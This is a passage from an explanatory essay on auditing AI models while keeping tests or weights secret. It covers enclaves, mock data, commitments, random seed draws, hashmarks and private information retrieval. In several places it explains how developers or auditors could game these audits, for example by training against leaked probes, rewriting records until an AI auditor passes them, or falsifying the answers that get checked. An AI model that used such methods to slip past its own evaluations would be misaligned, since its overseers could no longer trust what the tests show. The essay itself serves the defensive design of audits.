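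Epoch AI chose different terms for its collection of open problems. It charges for access to the programs that check solutions, and promises to grant access uniformly and give no one exclusive access. This arrangement still makes Epoch AI dependent on developers' money, but it no longer gives one developer an advantage over the others.

### Curators that sell training data

Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, point out that Scale AI, which sells training data as well as testing models, listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while evaluating their models. They worry that such a company has an incentive to design tests around its clients' strengths. (Maini also worked at DatologyAI, which is itself in the business of curating training data.)

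Even an honest company could favour its clients by accident. If the same experts write answers for training and later judge models, they may prefer the models that learned to write as they do. Bansal and Maini simulated this by using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of the experts at two competing companies. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. The researchers then trained one copy of a smaller model on each set of answers, had both copies respond to 805 new queries, and asked GPT-4o and Claude to pick the better response to each query.

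GPT-4o was almost evenly split, preferring the copy trained on its own answers 407 times and the other copy 396 times. Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers 489 times and the other copy 314 times. On the Elo scale, which Chatbot Arena has used for its rankings, the copies were 7 points apart with GPT-4o as the judge and 81 points apart with Claude. The choice of judge can therefore determine whether a ranking shows a tie or a clear winner.

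Bansal and Maini conclude that both judges favoured their own copy, and put the bias at 12.9 percent for GPT-4o and 10.5 percent for Claude. The experiment can't show that both were biased, because both percentages come from the same 93 verdicts (407 − 314 and 489 − 396). Claude may have been biased while GPT-4o was fair, or Claude's copy may have been better and GPT-4o's bias hid it. A third judge with no connection to either copy would have helped to separate these explanations. It is also unclear whether human experts would behave like the two models.

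Bansal and Maini say they don't see this effect in Scale AI's actual rankings. It is also less of a concern for tests that don't rely on anyone's taste, such as SWE-bench Pro, where a program checks whether the model's code works. Secrecy prevents outsiders from rejudging the answers to check for favouritism, though it doesn't cause such bias, since the same experts would have the same preferences on a public test.

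Bansal and Maini suggest that evaluators publish a statement of their financial interests and separate their evaluation staff from their sales staff, as financial firms must to prevent conflicts of interest. Publishing the statement would be easy and would reveal nothing about the test. Outsiders can't easily verify the separation of staff, so they would be safer with an evaluator that sells no training data.

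### Contesting a hidden result

People who fail a secret test can't show that a question was wrong or that the examiner misread their answer. American law has dealt with this problem in several ways.

In 1971 Detroit Edison, a power company, had six openings for instrument technicians at one of its plants. Ten employees applied, but none reached the required score on the company's aptitude tests, and the company gave the jobs to other people. Their union challenged this and asked for the questions and answer sheets. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, ordered the company to hand them over on condition that the union not show them to employees. In *Detroit Edison Co. v. NLRB* (1979), the Supreme Court rejected that order. It thought the union might accidentally leak the questions, and doubted that anyone could punish the union for breaking the conditions. The company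 had offered to show the tests to a psychologist of the union's choice, who would keep them confidential.

New York took a different approach to admissions tests in the same year. Its testing law required test makers to disclose the questions and correct answers after the results came out, and to give candidates copies of their own answers on request. Candidates still can't see the questions in advance, but they can check their scores afterwards. As a result, test makers have to write new questions more often.

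In 1981, soon after test makers began to release more of their questions, disclosure allowed a Florida student to show that the official answer to a geometry question on the PSAT, a practice version of the SAT, was wrong. The test makers then raised about 240,000 scores.

US tax law gives secrecy the strongest protection. Under section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't have to disclose how it selects returns for audit if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair enforcement. Cofone and Strandburg report that the IRS keeps both its scoring formula and individual taxpayers' scores secret. In a 2012 case they cite, a judge accepted that taxpayers could use their scores to avoid an audit.

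Secret audit selection harms taxpayers less than a secret aptitude test harms job applicants. Taxpayers can't contest their selection, but the audit itself relies on their own records, and they can dispute any additional tax in court. Secret selection is still a problem if the formula unfairly picks some groups more often, because they will struggle to prove it. For the employees at Detroit Edison, though, the decision rested entirely on the hidden questions. A developer whose model fails a hidden safety test is in much the same position. If the result can keep a model off the market, the developer needs some way to have the questions checked.

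### Remedies

Independent review is the most direct way to find faulty questions, and the reviewer doesn't need to read all of them. If 42 percent of the questions are faulty, a random sample of six has a 96 percent chance of including at least one faulty question. A sample of about 94 would estimate the error rate to within 10 percentage points. Reviewing that many questions as hard as FrontierMath's might take a specialist several months, but even the first six would have shown that something was wrong. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error.

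A reviewer could also settle disputes. If a developer challenges a result, an expert it chooses could read the disputed items under a duty of confidentiality, as Detroit Edison proposed for the union's psychologist. Each extra reader is another possible source of leaks, as the PCAOB learned from its own staff, so the evaluator should keep the group small and retire any item that leaks.

*Public samples* let everyone see what kind of questions a test contains. They can also reveal the error rate, but only if the curator picks them at random. If 42 percent of the problems are faulty, the chance that 12 random ones are all sound is about one in 700. But curators prefer to publish their best examples, and it is unclear how Epoch AI chose its 12. Samples also help developers prepare. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), therefore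 concludes that evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce contamination substantially.

*Publication on retirement* extends New York's rule to AI tests. Outsiders can then find errors and developers can contest their scores, but only after the results have influenced buyers and regulators. The evaluator also has to pay for new questions. For tests that must stay secret permanently, such as those with instructions for making weapons, ISED suggests describing how the evaluator built and validated the test, possibly with invented examples.

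Truong and colleagues recommend *private content with public design*, with the SAT as their model. The College Board, which owns the SAT, keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. This fits the four conditions of Cofone and Strandburg, because a developer that knows what a test measures can't easily exploit that knowledge without improving its model. But a public design doesn't reveal faulty questions. People knew that experts had written and vetted FrontierMath's problems, but couldn't tell from this that 42 percent contained errors.

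Truong and colleagues are also inconsistent about scoring. They treat the rule that turns answers into a total score as private and want the thresholds hidden too, but elsewhere they recommend publishing the scoring methods. Hidden scoring matters to a developer that wants to contest a result, because if it learns only that its model failed, it can't tell whether the model missed the threshold by one question or by a hundred. Evaluators should generally publish the scoring rule, and fix the rule if developers could game it.

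A published commitment proves that nobody changed the answer key, but does nothing to correct a wrong one.

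## Why privacy-preserving audits show the auditor's code to the audited party

In a privacy-preserving audit, the auditor's program runs on assets that the auditor never sees, such as a model's weights or a log of users' conversations. The people who check the program usually work for the audited party, and they want to read it before it runs. Unlike an outside expert who checks a secret test for faulty questions, the audited party has a model that it could train on what they read.

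### Mock data and code review

The US government's secure research centres already work in a similar way. A researcher analyses confidential data on a government computer, hands over the code and leaves without the results. An employee reviews the code, runs it and sends the results on. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* explains how to do much the same remotely with PySyft, the nonprofit's free software.

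In the tutorial, an AI company offers an auditor a log of prompts and answers from GPT-2, an early language model. The company uploads the log to a server along with *mock data*, a made-up log with the same size and columns. The auditor downloads the mock log, writes a program that scores how toxic the answers are, and submits the program once it works on the mock log. The company reads the code, runs it on the real log and releases the scores, so the auditor learns how toxic the answers were without reading any of them.

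In this simplest set-up the auditor has to trust the company a good deal. OpenMined acknowledges that the company could offer a fake log. The company also sees the result before the auditor does and passes it on, so it could apparently withhold or replace an embarrassing result.

LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion used this procedure in 2023 to let four outside researchers study logs from their recommendation systems, according to *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a case study on the British government's website. The raw data stayed on the companies' servers, and PySyft added enough random noise to the results to hide any one person's data, a technique called differential privacy. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how researchers sent Dailymotion their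 code and explained that they wanted to know whether its algorithm favoured suggestive videos. Dailymotion let the code run, and the researchers found no disproportionate promotion of highly suggestive videos.

### What the owner looks for

A dishonest auditor could submit a program that copies the model's weights to another server and then returns a plausible score. A programmer who reads the code has a good chance of noticing this. The program could also hide stolen data in the result, perhaps by listing users' conversations as "examples".

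An owner can prevent much of this without reading the code, by cutting the program off from the network and limiting what it may return. If the program may return only a score from 0.0 to 100.0 in steps of 0.1, there are 1,001 possible results, so each run can reveal at most 10 bits. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, take up 32 billion bits, so an auditor would need more than 3 billion runs to extract them.

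Such a limit works less well for user data and trade secrets, because a single bit can reveal too much. A program could return "yes" if a certain politician had asked the chatbot about cancer treatment, or if the model used a design that competitors had been guessing about. Differential privacy protects the politician but not the design. The owner has to understand the program to know what a "yes" means, so reading the code matters more for protecting facts that fit into a short answer than for protecting weights.

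Reading the code isn't fully reliable either. Programs usually import packages that other people wrote, and a reviewer who reads only the auditor's own code can miss what a package does.

### The 2024 pilot

In 2024 OpenMined tried out the review process with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The trial used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, in place of AISI's confidential tests (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*).

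Each organisation put its asset on its own server, along with a mock version to use in writing the evaluation. Both then reviewed and signed all the code that would run in a secure enclave, which OpenMined had set up in Microsoft's cloud. The enclave's attestation let them check that it was running the software they expected. The enclave received the model and the questions through encrypted channels, ran the evaluation, sent the result to the researcher who had proposed it, and shut down.

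The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the assets, running the evaluation and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4 percent of the total. Most of the other 27 minutes were spent preparing the computation and agreeing to it. Beers and Toner say only that running the evaluation took "under two hours".

A real evaluation would probably take much longer to approve than the pilot, whose participants had no secrets at stake and had already decided to cooperate. The pilot's program could also be short, because it put five questions to a small model. Even so, *Double Blind Evals* names legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Some participants also wanted a simpler display, like the padlock that indicates a secure connection in a web browser. That would help people willing to rely on someone else's review,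 but the company that owns the weights may want to do its own.

In the pilot, Anthropic could see the evaluation code but not the questions, and AISI could see the model's architecture but not its weights. Neither side risked anything, because the model and the questions were already public. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, two organisations first protected real secrets this way in a 2026 pilot with Google DeepMind.

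### When the program is part of the secret

Reading the code does no harm if all the secrets are in the data. In a classic puzzle from cryptography, two millionaires want to find out who is richer without revealing how much they own. They can both read a program that compares two numbers and prints the name of the richer one, because the code contains nothing about either fortune.

*Double Blind Evals* points out that AI evaluations are different because the evaluation code often contains secrets too. The owner needs to know what the program will do with its assets, and the auditor needs to hide what it is testing. These needs conflict whenever knowing what the program does is enough to work out the test.

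The auditor can try to avoid the conflict by moving the secrets out of the code and into a hidden data file. In the extreme case, the program would do nothing but carry out the instructions in that file. The owner could then read every line of code without learning anything about the test, but it also couldn't tell what the program would do to its weights or its users' data. How much the auditor can usefully hide this way depends on the kind of program.

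**A generic harness** reveals the least. It reads prompts from a file, sends each one to the model, compares the answers with a hidden key and returns the share that match. *TRUCE* uses this scoring rule as its basic case, and AISI's code in the pilot also took its questions from a separate dataset. The owner learns the format and the scoring rule, and may learn the number of questions if the auditor supplies a mock test of the same size, but it can't memorise the questions.

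A scorer that looks for particular words can reveal what the test is about. In a project by EleutherAI, an AI research group, and OpenMined, an evaluator searched more than 200,000 documents of private training data for dangerous biological knowledge. The search terms were "subtilis", "RSV" and "influenza", fairly harmless organisms used as stand-ins for more dangerous ones. EleutherAI acted as the developer, so it could review the code before it ran and inspect the results before releasing them.

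EleutherAI had no reason to cheat, but a developer that had one could read the three terms, remove every document containing them from the copy it offered for audit, and pass even though its model had trained on those documents. Meta's staff used popular search terms in a similar way to clean up the Ad Library in Japan. If the terms concerned real pathogens, the list itself might be sensitive, because the developer could learn from it which pathogens the government was worried about.

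If the evaluator put the search terms in a hidden file, the developer would see only generic search code and could not tell whether it was approving a search for "influenza" or for a customer's name. The developer could require the program to return only the number of matching documents, but even a count of one could confirm that the customer was in the data.

A probe aimed at one behaviour is harder to disguise. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot recommends its developer's products over a competitor's. The auditor's program asks each question twice, swapping the two company names the second time, and counts how often the recommendation changes. The auditor can keep the questions and names in a hidden file, but anyone who reads the code can see that it swaps two names and compares the answers. The developer could then train the model to be even-handed in direct comparisons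 and leave it biased when a user simply asks what to buy.

An AI auditor gives away the most if the owner can read its instructions. *Auditor-in-a-Box* (2026) describes a prototype in which a language model runs inside an enclave, reads one side's private records and answers questions about them, such as whether a company used certain personal data in training. Only the written description of what to look for changes between a search for bioweapon plans and a search for people's political opinions, so the owner learns almost nothing from reading the software without that description.

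In the prototype, both sides therefore sign the instructions as well as the code. But the language model is publicly available, so an owner that has read the instructions can run an identical auditor on its own computers. The owner can then rewrite its records until they pass and submit the rewritten version.

*Auditor-in-a-Box* suggests a compromise for a different case, in which an AI company monitors its customers' conversations for misuse. The company and the customer sign a description of the permitted topics. The model in the enclave checks each of the company's questions against this description, runs only those that fit, and can return as little as one bit per question. An auditor could use the same arrangement to hide its exact question from an owner that had approved the general subject. The owner would then depend on a language model's judgment of what fits, and a dishonest auditor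 might find a wording that gets past it. The prototype has not yet been tested against a determined attacker.

### Whose secrets get protected

Bucknall and colleagues argue that proposals for private audits, such as OpenMined's 2023 procedure, mostly protect the model's owner and neglect the evaluator. Two other proposals use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data behind it, but both assume that the owner can see the whole audit. Another describes technical, physical and legal ways to give evaluators deeper access, but focuses on preventing leaks of the developer's property.

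They partly blame a difference in bargaining power. Evaluations are mostly voluntary, so an owner that dislikes the evaluator's terms can refuse to take part. Beers and Toner similarly note that owners in OpenMined's deployments could reject any research question, and they want legislation that would make companies cooperate with important research. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly designed legal requirement could give evaluators too much power and put the security of models at risk.

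The charge of neglect is too strong for test *data*, because in 2024 *TRUCE* had already proposed several ways to hide test questions from a model's owner, and the pilot with AISI had the same aim. The charge is fairer for test *code*, because *TRUCE* mainly considers simple scoring rules that reveal little, and the pilot showed Anthropic all the code that would run.

Owners have good reason to insist on inspecting any code that accesses their models. Bucknall and colleagues estimate that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train. An owner can't recall weights once someone has copied them, whereas an auditor can replace most leaked tests.

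A second argument for openness is that the owner knows its model best. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic's view that it could have helped the evaluator now called METR find more concerning behaviour if Anthropic had known more about the audit method. They reply that the owner could provide much of this help by telling the evaluator more about the model. The evaluator might waste some time rediscovering what the owner already knew, but it would stay more independent.

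The security argument is stronger, but it doesn't show that the owner must be the one to read the code. The owner needs assurance about what the program can take and send out, and someone else could provide that. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that sees the whole evaluation and tells each side only what it needs to know. They expect this to be politically difficult because owners would have to give up some control.

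*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) gives a regulator part of this role. The auditor agrees on the code and test data with the regulator and uploads both, encrypted, to an enclave. The owner uploads its model, also encrypted, and does not read the auditor's code. The enclave runs the code in a sandbox, which keeps it from interfering with the rest of the system, and releases a single aggregated result and fingerprints of the model and the audit.

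This suits a benchmark that returns one score, because so little information can leave the enclave. In an audit of user logs, one bit could expose a person, so the owner would also have to trust the regulator to notice if the auditor asks a question it shouldn't.

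## Publishing the procedure and drawing the sample late

An auditor can let a developer read all of the audit code and still surprise the developer, provided that the code contains nothing the developer could use to prepare. Cipher designers have long worked this way, following a rule known as Kerckhoffs's principle. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the equipment and the manual. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can easily change, should have to stay secret. An army can replace a key in minutes, but it may need months to introduce a new system.

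An audit's method can likewise be public, with the test items or the random seed as the secret key. The seed is easier to protect because it doesn't exist until someone draws it. *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection* (Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, 2008) recommends that election officials generate a seed only after the results are irrevocably fixed. They can then publish it at once.

### Dice and paper ballots

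A risk-limiting audit compares randomly chosen paper ballots with the machine count of an election. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, define the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong. The sample is often tiny. If the voting system records how it read each ballot, their rule for a 10 percent risk limit lets the auditors stop after

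$$n \ge \frac{4.8}{m}$$

ballots without a discrepancy, where $m$ is the winning margin divided by the number of ballots cast.

Texas began its first legally required statewide audit of this kind in November 2026. According to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026), the winner's margin was nearly 1.2 million out of about 10 million ballots. By Lindeman and Stark's rule, a sample of about 40 ballots would be enough, though Texas may use a different rule. Anyone who could predict those 40 could falsify the machine's record of all the others without the audit detecting it.

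Colorado has audited its elections this way since 2017. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) sets out the order of the steps for counties whose machines record each ballot:

1. On the tenth day after the election, each county finishes its count and completes a manifest, a list of how many ballots each batch contains and where the batch is stored. It computes a fingerprint, or hash, of the manifest and of the machine's record of every ballot, and sends the files and hashes to the state. The paper stays in sealed containers.
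2. On the thirteenth day, the state holds a public meeting. Members of the public, chosen at random, take turns rolling a ten-sided die to produce a seed of at least 20 digits, which the state publishes immediately.
3. A public program turns the seed into a list of ballots, and the state publishes the list before midnight.
4. People from different parties check the seals, fetch the ballots and record the votes on them. The state compares these with the machine's record. If the result doesn't satisfy the risk limit, the state draws more ballots, if necessary until officials have counted all of them by hand.

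The Colorado Department of State (2025) reports that county clerks counted ballots until 14 November 2025 and that the department drew the seed on 17 November. Its announcement, *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025), gives the seed as 54023377576816319259.

Auditors use the manifest to match each number the program draws to a paper ballot. In an example from Lindeman and Stark, batch 1 contains 227 ballots and batch 2 contains 903. If the program draws number 1,000, the auditors fetch the 773rd ballot in batch 2. A county that could edit the manifest after the draw could make number 1,000 refer to a different ballot.

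Observers can check the sample without trusting the official computer. Orange County, California, publishes its seed and the name of its sampling program, and its Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* page points observers to an independent online tool for reproducing the sample.

Colorado's order leaves a small gap because the state chooses which contests to audit by the Friday after the election, a week before the count ends. An insider who planned to falsify a result could avoid those contests. The auditors record the votes in every contest on each ballot they draw, so they might notice the fraud anyway, but the state sets the sample size for the chosen contests only. Rule 25 also doesn't require the state to publish the counties' hashes. If only the state has them, they prevent a county from secretly changing its files, but the public can't use them to check the state.

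A hash also can't correct a record that was already wrong. Lindeman and Stark warn that a risk-limiting audit may be "mere theater" without convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots. They recommend checking that the number of ballots in the manifest matches the number in the election results.

Calandrino and colleagues point out that a skilled cheat can swap in loaded dice or make one side sticky in full view of an audience, so it matters how much of the seed each person controls. In Pennsylvania, ten state employees took turns rolling, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026). In Georgia, twenty participants each rolled one die at a public event, according to Homan's *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month's election* (2026). If 19 of those 20 people cheated and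 controlled their dice perfectly, the one honest roll would leave only ten possible seeds.

Calandrino and colleagues propose that each interested party instead roll dice at home, write down 50 digits and put them in a sealed envelope. Officials open all the envelopes in public, and a program combines the digits into one seed. Even if only one party was honest and kept its digits secret, there are $10^{50}$ possibilities, far too many for the others to plan for.

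### Declarations in a mailbox

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. A factory that makes reactor fuel receives and ships uranium all the time, and posting inspectors there permanently would be expensive. The IAEA therefore combines "mailbox" declarations with random, short-notice inspections at some plants.

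The operator regularly files declarations in a mailbox, listing the material it has received, processed and shipped, and can't change them afterwards. It then keeps the declared items on site for an agreed time. The IAEA decides at random when to send inspectors and tells the operator only shortly before they arrive. The inspectors open the mailbox, choose items from the declarations and measure them.

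An operator that has diverted uranium must therefore decide what to declare before it knows whether anyone will check. If it declares the true amounts, its books will show a shortage. If it claims that a half-empty container is full, an inspector may weigh it. If the operator could file its declaration after hearing from the inspectors, it could safely lie whenever they weren't coming.

The agreed storage time matters as well. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the chance of an inspection is 2 percent on any day. If the operator could ship a falsely declared container the same day, there would be a 2 percent chance of an inspection while it was there. If the container has to stay for ten days, the chance rises to

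$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18,$$

or 18 percent, without any additional inspections. The inspectors would still have to pick that container from the list.

### Drawing 400 prompts from 10,000

The same order of steps works for auditing an AI model. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice. The auditor has 10,000 secret prompts, but experts have to read each answer and have time for only 400.

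1. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights and settings, which commits it to that version.
2. The auditor publishes 10,000 numbered commitments, one for each prompt and its scoring instructions, along with the program that will draw the sample.
3. Each side picks a long random number and publishes a commitment to it.
4. Both sides reveal their numbers. The program combines them into a seed and draws 400 of the 10,000 prompts.
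5. The auditor runs these prompts on the model and scores the answers. It then opens the 400 commitments, either to the developer or to a referee, who checks that the prompts are the ones the auditor committed to.

The first two steps can come in either order, but both must come before the reveal. The other 9,600 prompts stay hidden from the developer and are available for later audits.

If 1 percent of the prompts in the pool trigger dangerous advice, the sample has a 98 percent chance of including at least one, by the detection formula given earlier. If the true rate is 5 percent, the standard error of the measured rate is about 1.1 percentage points.

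The prompts are already secret, so the random draw mainly prevents the auditor from cheating. Without it, an auditor could run all 10,000 prompts and report the 400 worst results to hurt the developer, or the 400 best to help it. The draw also limits the damage from a leak, because a developer that had stolen 400 of the prompts would have seen only about 16 of the 400 in the sample.

The hash of the weights doesn't prove that the committed model wrote the answers, since a developer that hosts the test can still swap models or edit the answers. The auditor therefore needs to have the committed file run, for example, on a referee's computer or in a secure enclave.

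### Wrong order, chosen seeds and guessable commitments

If the sample is drawn before the developer has fixed its model, a developer with a stolen copy of the pool needs to train on only 400 prompts instead of 10,000. If it is drawn before the auditor has fixed the pool, the auditor knows which numbers were drawn and can assign especially easy or hard prompts to them.

Letting one side pick the seed is just as bad, even if every step happens in the right order. Suppose the auditor has secretly tested the model on the whole pool and found that it fails on 5 percent of the prompts. The auditor can then privately try a million seeds. One will probably give a sample with a failure rate of about 1 percent, and another a sample with about 11 percent. The auditor can announce whichever seed it prefers, and everyone who reruns the program will get the same 400 prompts.

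Both sides commit to their random numbers before revealing them. If the developer announced its number before the auditor had committed to one, the auditor could try a million numbers and pick the one that gave the seed it preferred when combined with the developer's.

Commitments leave one loophole. The side that reveals second can work out the seed first and, if it dislikes the sample, claim that its computer has crashed. If the only consequence is a new draw, one such excuse can raise a 5 percent chance of a favorable sample to almost 10 percent. The rules should therefore treat the audit as failed if the audited party refuses to reveal, and as void if the auditor refuses.

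The two sides could also use a public source of random numbers that neither controls, as long as they agree beforehand which future output will count. Science News' *There's no cheating this random number generator* describes how researchers, including a physicist at NIST, produce such numbers in a way that prevents hidden tampering.

A commitment also fails to hide its contents if the other side can guess them. Suppose an auditor publishes the hash of "Question 17: yes". The developer can hash both "Question 17: yes" and "Question 17: no" and see which one matches. For 10,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each, the developer would need at most 40,000 hashes, which an ordinary laptop can compute in well under a second.

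The auditor can prevent this by adding a long random string to each item before hashing it and keeping the string secret until opening the commitment. The developer would then have to guess the string as well as the answer. Each item needs its own string, so the auditor can open one commitment without helping anyone guess the rest. Without these strings, the hash still prevents the auditor from changing the answer later, so people may not notice that it no longer hides the answer.

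### When the pool can be public

Colorado doesn't need to hide its list of ballots because voters have already marked them and the county has already reported how the machine read each one. Knowing that ballot 1,000 might be sampled doesn't help anyone who can no longer change the ballot or the machine's record of it.

An auditor can treat a developer's records the same way. Suppose a regulator wants to check how a company's chatbot responds to users who mention suicide. The company has a million conversations and can read all of them. If it commits to each conversation separately before the draw, it can't rewrite the ones the regulator selects.

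However, the company could delete embarrassing conversations before committing to the log. The regulator could guard against this by having testers pose as users beforehand and then checking that their conversations are in the log. If the company had deleted 10 percent of its embarrassing conversations, the chance that all 30 test conversations would survive is about 4 percent. This assumes that the company was as likely to delete the test conversations as the others, so the testers would have to provoke answers that the company would want to hide.

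Test prompts are different because a developer can train on a public pool before it commits to a model. The auditor can publish the prompts after the developer has committed, but can't then rely on them to test the next model.

A public pool can still work if preparing for everything in it makes the model what the auditor wants it to be. For example, the pool might contain every dangerous drug interaction in a pharmacists' handbook. Training a model to recognise all of them makes it safer, and the auditor can test a random sample to check that it does recognise them. The auditor should vary the wording, because the model may have learned to recognise the interactions only in the handbook's phrasing.

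### Proving that a secret rule was followed

Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the method can be public. When it can't, a commitment can at least show that the people in charge didn't change the rule partway through. *Accountable Algorithms* (Joshua Kroll and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to decisions that computers make about people, with tools that include commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and fair random choices.

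Suppose an agency uses a secret rule to decide whose tax returns to examine. It publishes a commitment to the rule before it receives any returns. For each decision, it then issues a zero-knowledge proof that the decision came from applying the committed rule to that taxpayer's data. The taxpayer learns that the agency didn't invent a special rule for her, but doesn't learn the rule. A court could later order the agency to open the commitment. A summary of the approach, also titled *Accountable Algorithms*, calls this a "commit-and-prove" protocol and says it can work even if all or part of the policy stays secret.

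Any random choices in the procedure need the same treatment. An article on LSE Blogs describes the goal as random choices that others can reproduce but the software's operators can't predict. An agency could achieve this by committing to a secret number and later combining it with public dice rolls.

An AI evaluator could use the method to prove that it held two developers to the same hidden standard, or that it didn't move the pass mark after seeing a score. But the proof would work just as well if the pass mark were badly chosen. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) objects to Kroll and colleagues on similar grounds, arguing that technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination because its causes often lie in broader social processes rather than in the code. The proofs do have this limit, but a court that opens the commitment can judge whether the rule itself was acceptable.

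### Publishing only the hashes of the answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes that a test whose answer key would be dangerous to publish be released with its questions in plain text and only the hashes of the correct answers. A developer puts a question to its model, hashes the model's answer and checks whether the result matches the published hash.

The organiser doesn't need to know the answers either. Each expert sends in questions with hashed answers, and the organiser passes the questions to the other experts, who return their own hashed answers. The organiser keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and their hashes match. Changing a single letter of an answer produces a completely different hash, so each question needs one exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical.

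Bricman adds the question to the answer before hashing, which gives less protection than the random padding described above. It forces an attacker to start afresh with each question instead of using one prepared table of hashes for all of them. But the question is public, so anyone can still test likely answers. Secret padding would prevent this, but it would also prevent developers from using the hashmark to check their models' answers.

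Bricman's partial remedy is to make each guess slow. With the settings he suggests, computing one hash takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. An attacker with a list of 10,000 chemical names would need about a week to try them all, or less than two hours with 100 cores. Using a language model to put the most likely names first could shorten the search considerably. Obscure answers are harder to guess, but the questions may draw attention to dangerous topics.

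Hashmarks are also unsuitable for auditing a developer that wants to mislead. The developer could falsely claim a perfect score, or report a low one to make a dangerous model look harmless. Bricman acknowledges that the method is useful only to people who want to know what their own models can do. An auditor would have to run the model independently, and could then keep the answer key private instead of publishing hashes of the answers.

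### Checking a benchmark that stays private

An outside auditor can estimate how many of a secret benchmark's questions are faulty by reading a random sample, but a dishonest owner might swap in better questions for the audit. *TRUCE* prevents this with cryptographic commitments. The owner commits to each question and answer separately, and the auditor then picks 100 of them at random. The owner opens those commitments and the auditor checks the contents. A single commitment to the whole file wouldn't work as well, because the owner would normally have to reveal every question to open it.

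If all 100 items are sound, the auditor declares at least 95 percent of the benchmark sound. By the detection formula, a benchmark below that threshold has at most about a 0.6 percent chance of passing.

The rule will often reject good benchmarks, though. If only 1 percent of the items are faulty, the auditor will still find at least one fault, and refuse to approve the benchmark, about 63 percent of the time. Publishing the number of faults found and the error rate they suggest would often be more useful. Reviewing items one at a time also can't detect problems with the whole collection, such as a missing subject or hundreds of nearly identical questions.

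The owner could still show the auditor a good benchmark and test models on a worse one. *TRUCE* therefore requires the owner to give the same commitments to the auditor and to the developers whose models it tests. During each test, the owner must also prove that it is using the committed questions. It can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, or more simply by running the test in a secure enclave that checks the questions against the commitments.

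In *TRUCE* the auditor picks the 100 numbers, which is enough to convince the auditor. But a developer that fails the test may suspect that the auditor colluded with the benchmark's owner by asking for 100 items the owner had carefully prepared. Drawing the numbers from a public seed after the owner has published its commitments would address that suspicion.

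## Hiding which answers the auditor reads

Commitments can stop an auditor from swapping its questions, but they don't stop a provider from falsifying just the answers the auditor will count, much as Meta deleted the ads regulators were likely to find. Godinot and colleagues therefore propose a protocol that hides from the provider which of its answers the auditor reads.

### How a few changes pass the test

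The fairness test measures the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between the rates at which a model gives positive decisions to two groups. Suppose a regulator sends a bank 10,000 loan applications, half from men and half from women. The bank's model approves 3,000 of the men (60 percent) and 2,700 of the women (54 percent). The gap is 0.06, so the bank fails if the regulator allows a gap of at most 0.05.

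The bank has to reduce the gap by 0.01. It can do this by reporting 50 of the women's refusals as approvals (0.01 × 5,000, using the formula given earlier).

Check queries with known answers can expose this. If the provider alters $m$ of $n$ answers, each check query has a chance of $m/n$ of being among them. Godinot and colleagues also allow for the provider recognising some check queries and answering those honestly. If $q$ is the chance that it fails to recognise one, $k$ check queries expose the manipulation with probability

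$$1 - \left(1 - q\,\frac{m}{n}\right)^k.$$

With 20 check queries and a $q$ of 0.8, the regulator has only an 8 percent chance of catching the bank's 50 changes.

Without such outside knowledge, the auditor would have almost no evidence to work with. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained detectors to notice when a developer had reported its model's answer to a different input. Given only yes-or-no answers, the detectors did no better than guessing, however many queries they had. Access to the models' internal values raised their average score to about 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Providers rarely allow such access, and a determined one might falsify the internal values too.

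### Reading an answer without revealing which one

In the protocol, the provider and the auditor agree on a large candidate set, say 50,000 loan applications. The provider runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers. The auditor then secretly picks 10,000 at random and fetches their answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading a database entry without revealing to the database's owner which entry was read. The provider can't concentrate its changes on the audited applications because it doesn't know which ones they are.

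Suppose the answers are in a grid with three columns, and the auditor wants the second. The auditor encrypts the numbers 0, 1 and 0 separately and sends them to the provider. The encrypted numbers look like random noise, so the provider can't tell which one is the 1, but this type of encryption lets it do arithmetic on them without decrypting them. The provider multiplies each column by its encrypted number and adds up the results. Multiplying by zero removes the first and third columns, which leaves an encrypted copy of the second that only the auditor can read. The provider has to process the whole grid for every request, because if it could skip a column, it would know that the auditor didn't want that one.

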